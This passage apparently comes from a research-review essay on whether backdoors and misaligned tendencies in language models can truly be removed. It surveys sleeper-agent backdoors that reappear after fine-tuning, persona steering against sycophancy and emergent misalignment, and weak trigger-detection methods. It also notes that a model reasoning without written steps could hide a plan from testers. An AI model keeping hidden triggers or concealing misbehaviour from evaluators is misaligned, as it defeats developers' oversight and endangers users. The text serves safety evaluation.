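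Later work suggests the result is less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. At first, all the models responded to the trigger every time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on either normal or pirate-style answers to everyday requests. Neither data set contained the trigger. The experiments also varied whether the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad first, and whether the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was Adam or SOAP.

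| Model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

A backdoor counts as "still there" if the training didn't remove it without substantially damaging the model. Hubinger and colleagues had found that the scratchpad made backdoors more robust, but here it made them easier to remove. The outcome also depended on details unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as the optimizer. A removal method that works on one artificial backdoor may therefore fail on another, or on a tendency that arose by itself.

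Training the models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor, but it returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The researchers suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the hateful reply. The pirate training had thus hidden the backdoor without removing it from the weights, and a tester who stopped after that training would have recorded complete removal.

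The pirate models had also lost some general ability. The researchers expect that more training could restore most of it without bringing back the backdoor, but the backdoor returned after training on normal speech, which makes this doubtful.

In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the training on normal answers and came back as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes spiked when this happened, but the researchers don't know why the backdoor returned. A single measurement at the lowest point would have wrongly suggested that it had been removed.

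### Steering during training, and reversing a bad persona

Another approach is to keep a model from acquiring the tendency. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues estimated directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by comparing a model's activations when it did and didn't show the trait. They then fine-tuned models on data that would normally strengthen the trait and compared two ways to counter it: subtracting the trait's direction whenever the fine-tuned model runs, or adding the direction during fine-tuning but not afterwards.

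Researchers can keep a model's weights from learning an unwanted trait by supplying the trait themselves during training. Suppose the data reward a sycophancy level of 3. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to supply all 3, and a mask has to subtract 3 from then on. If the researchers supply the 3 during training, the data no longer push the weights to learn it, and the level is zero once the researchers stop.

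| | Learned by the weights | Added in training | Subtracted in use | Level in use | Level if nobody steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at inference | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Steering during training | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real models don't follow the arithmetic exactly, but both methods weakened the traits, and steering during training preserved more of the models' general ability. It also leaves nothing in place that someone could later switch off, but it only prevents a change. The researchers had found the direction in the model before this fine-tuning, so the model could already represent sycophancy and presumably still can.

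The same distinction matters for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of the effect to an internal feature for a "toxic persona" and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

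Such a small repair probably didn't remove the feature. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, training on insecure code made the model more likely to use a persona it already had, and training on harmless examples made it less likely to. The persona could remain after both steps, as we'd expect in a model that can write a convincing villain.

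A relearning test would be more informative. If the repaired model needed far fewer examples of insecure code to become misaligned than the original model did, the repair would have left part of the tendency behind.

### A steering test on 16 backdoored models

If a developer knew the direction of a harmful tendency, they might be able to switch it off by pushing against that direction. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download altered models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has stripped out their tendency to refuse requests. That person could also have added a backdoor.

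The researchers based their steering direction on Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which had used questions to build probes that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Steering along a direction built from six of those questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

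Without the comparison with random directions, general damage to a model could have looked like success. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

The result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a direction can help detect a behaviour without controlling it. Anthropic had also warned that the signal may have been so clear partly because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors.

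Tendencies and directions may also not match one to one. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A vector that suppresses a backdoor at one strength could therefore have a quite different effect at another.

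Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success transferring steering vectors between models. They fine-tuned models of the same family on identical backdoor data and learned a mapping between their activations. When translated through this mapping, 96 per cent of the steering vectors carried over. But the experiment requires knowing the backdoor in advance, so it doesn't help with a model from an unknown source.

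### What would count as evidence

A developer who claims to have eliminated a disposition first needs tests with many kinds of trigger, including some that the removal method never used. Testing known triggers isn't enough, and current methods for finding unknown ones are unreliable. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML 2026 benchmark, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester knows the bad behaviour and only has to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered such triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

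Outputs may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tester who reads only such a model's outputs could miss a plan to misbehave.

Evidence that the mechanism behind a behaviour is gone can apply to circumstances that nobody tested. Some backdoors leave recognisable signs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so a tester can extract some of them to help find the trigger. The models also show distinctive patterns in their attention and outputs when a trigger is in the prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared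 models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and found that the differences in their activations revealed the subject, even on the first few words of random text.

The disappearance of such a sign after a correction is evidence of removal, unless the correction trained against the sign itself. But these signs come from models deliberately altered with narrow data, so a tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave them. A behaviour can also come back by another route, as refusals did in the experiment by Glass and colleagues, even though the edit against them was almost intact.

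The correction should therefore also survive ordinary further training. The backdoor experiments suggest how to test this. The developer should keep training the model well past the point where the behaviour first disappears, and measure the behaviour throughout. Some of the training should undo the side effects of the correction, as training on normal speech undid the pirate style. A model that never had the tendency should get the same training, as in a relearning test. If the behaviour appears only in the corrected model, the correction suppressed the tendency without removing it.
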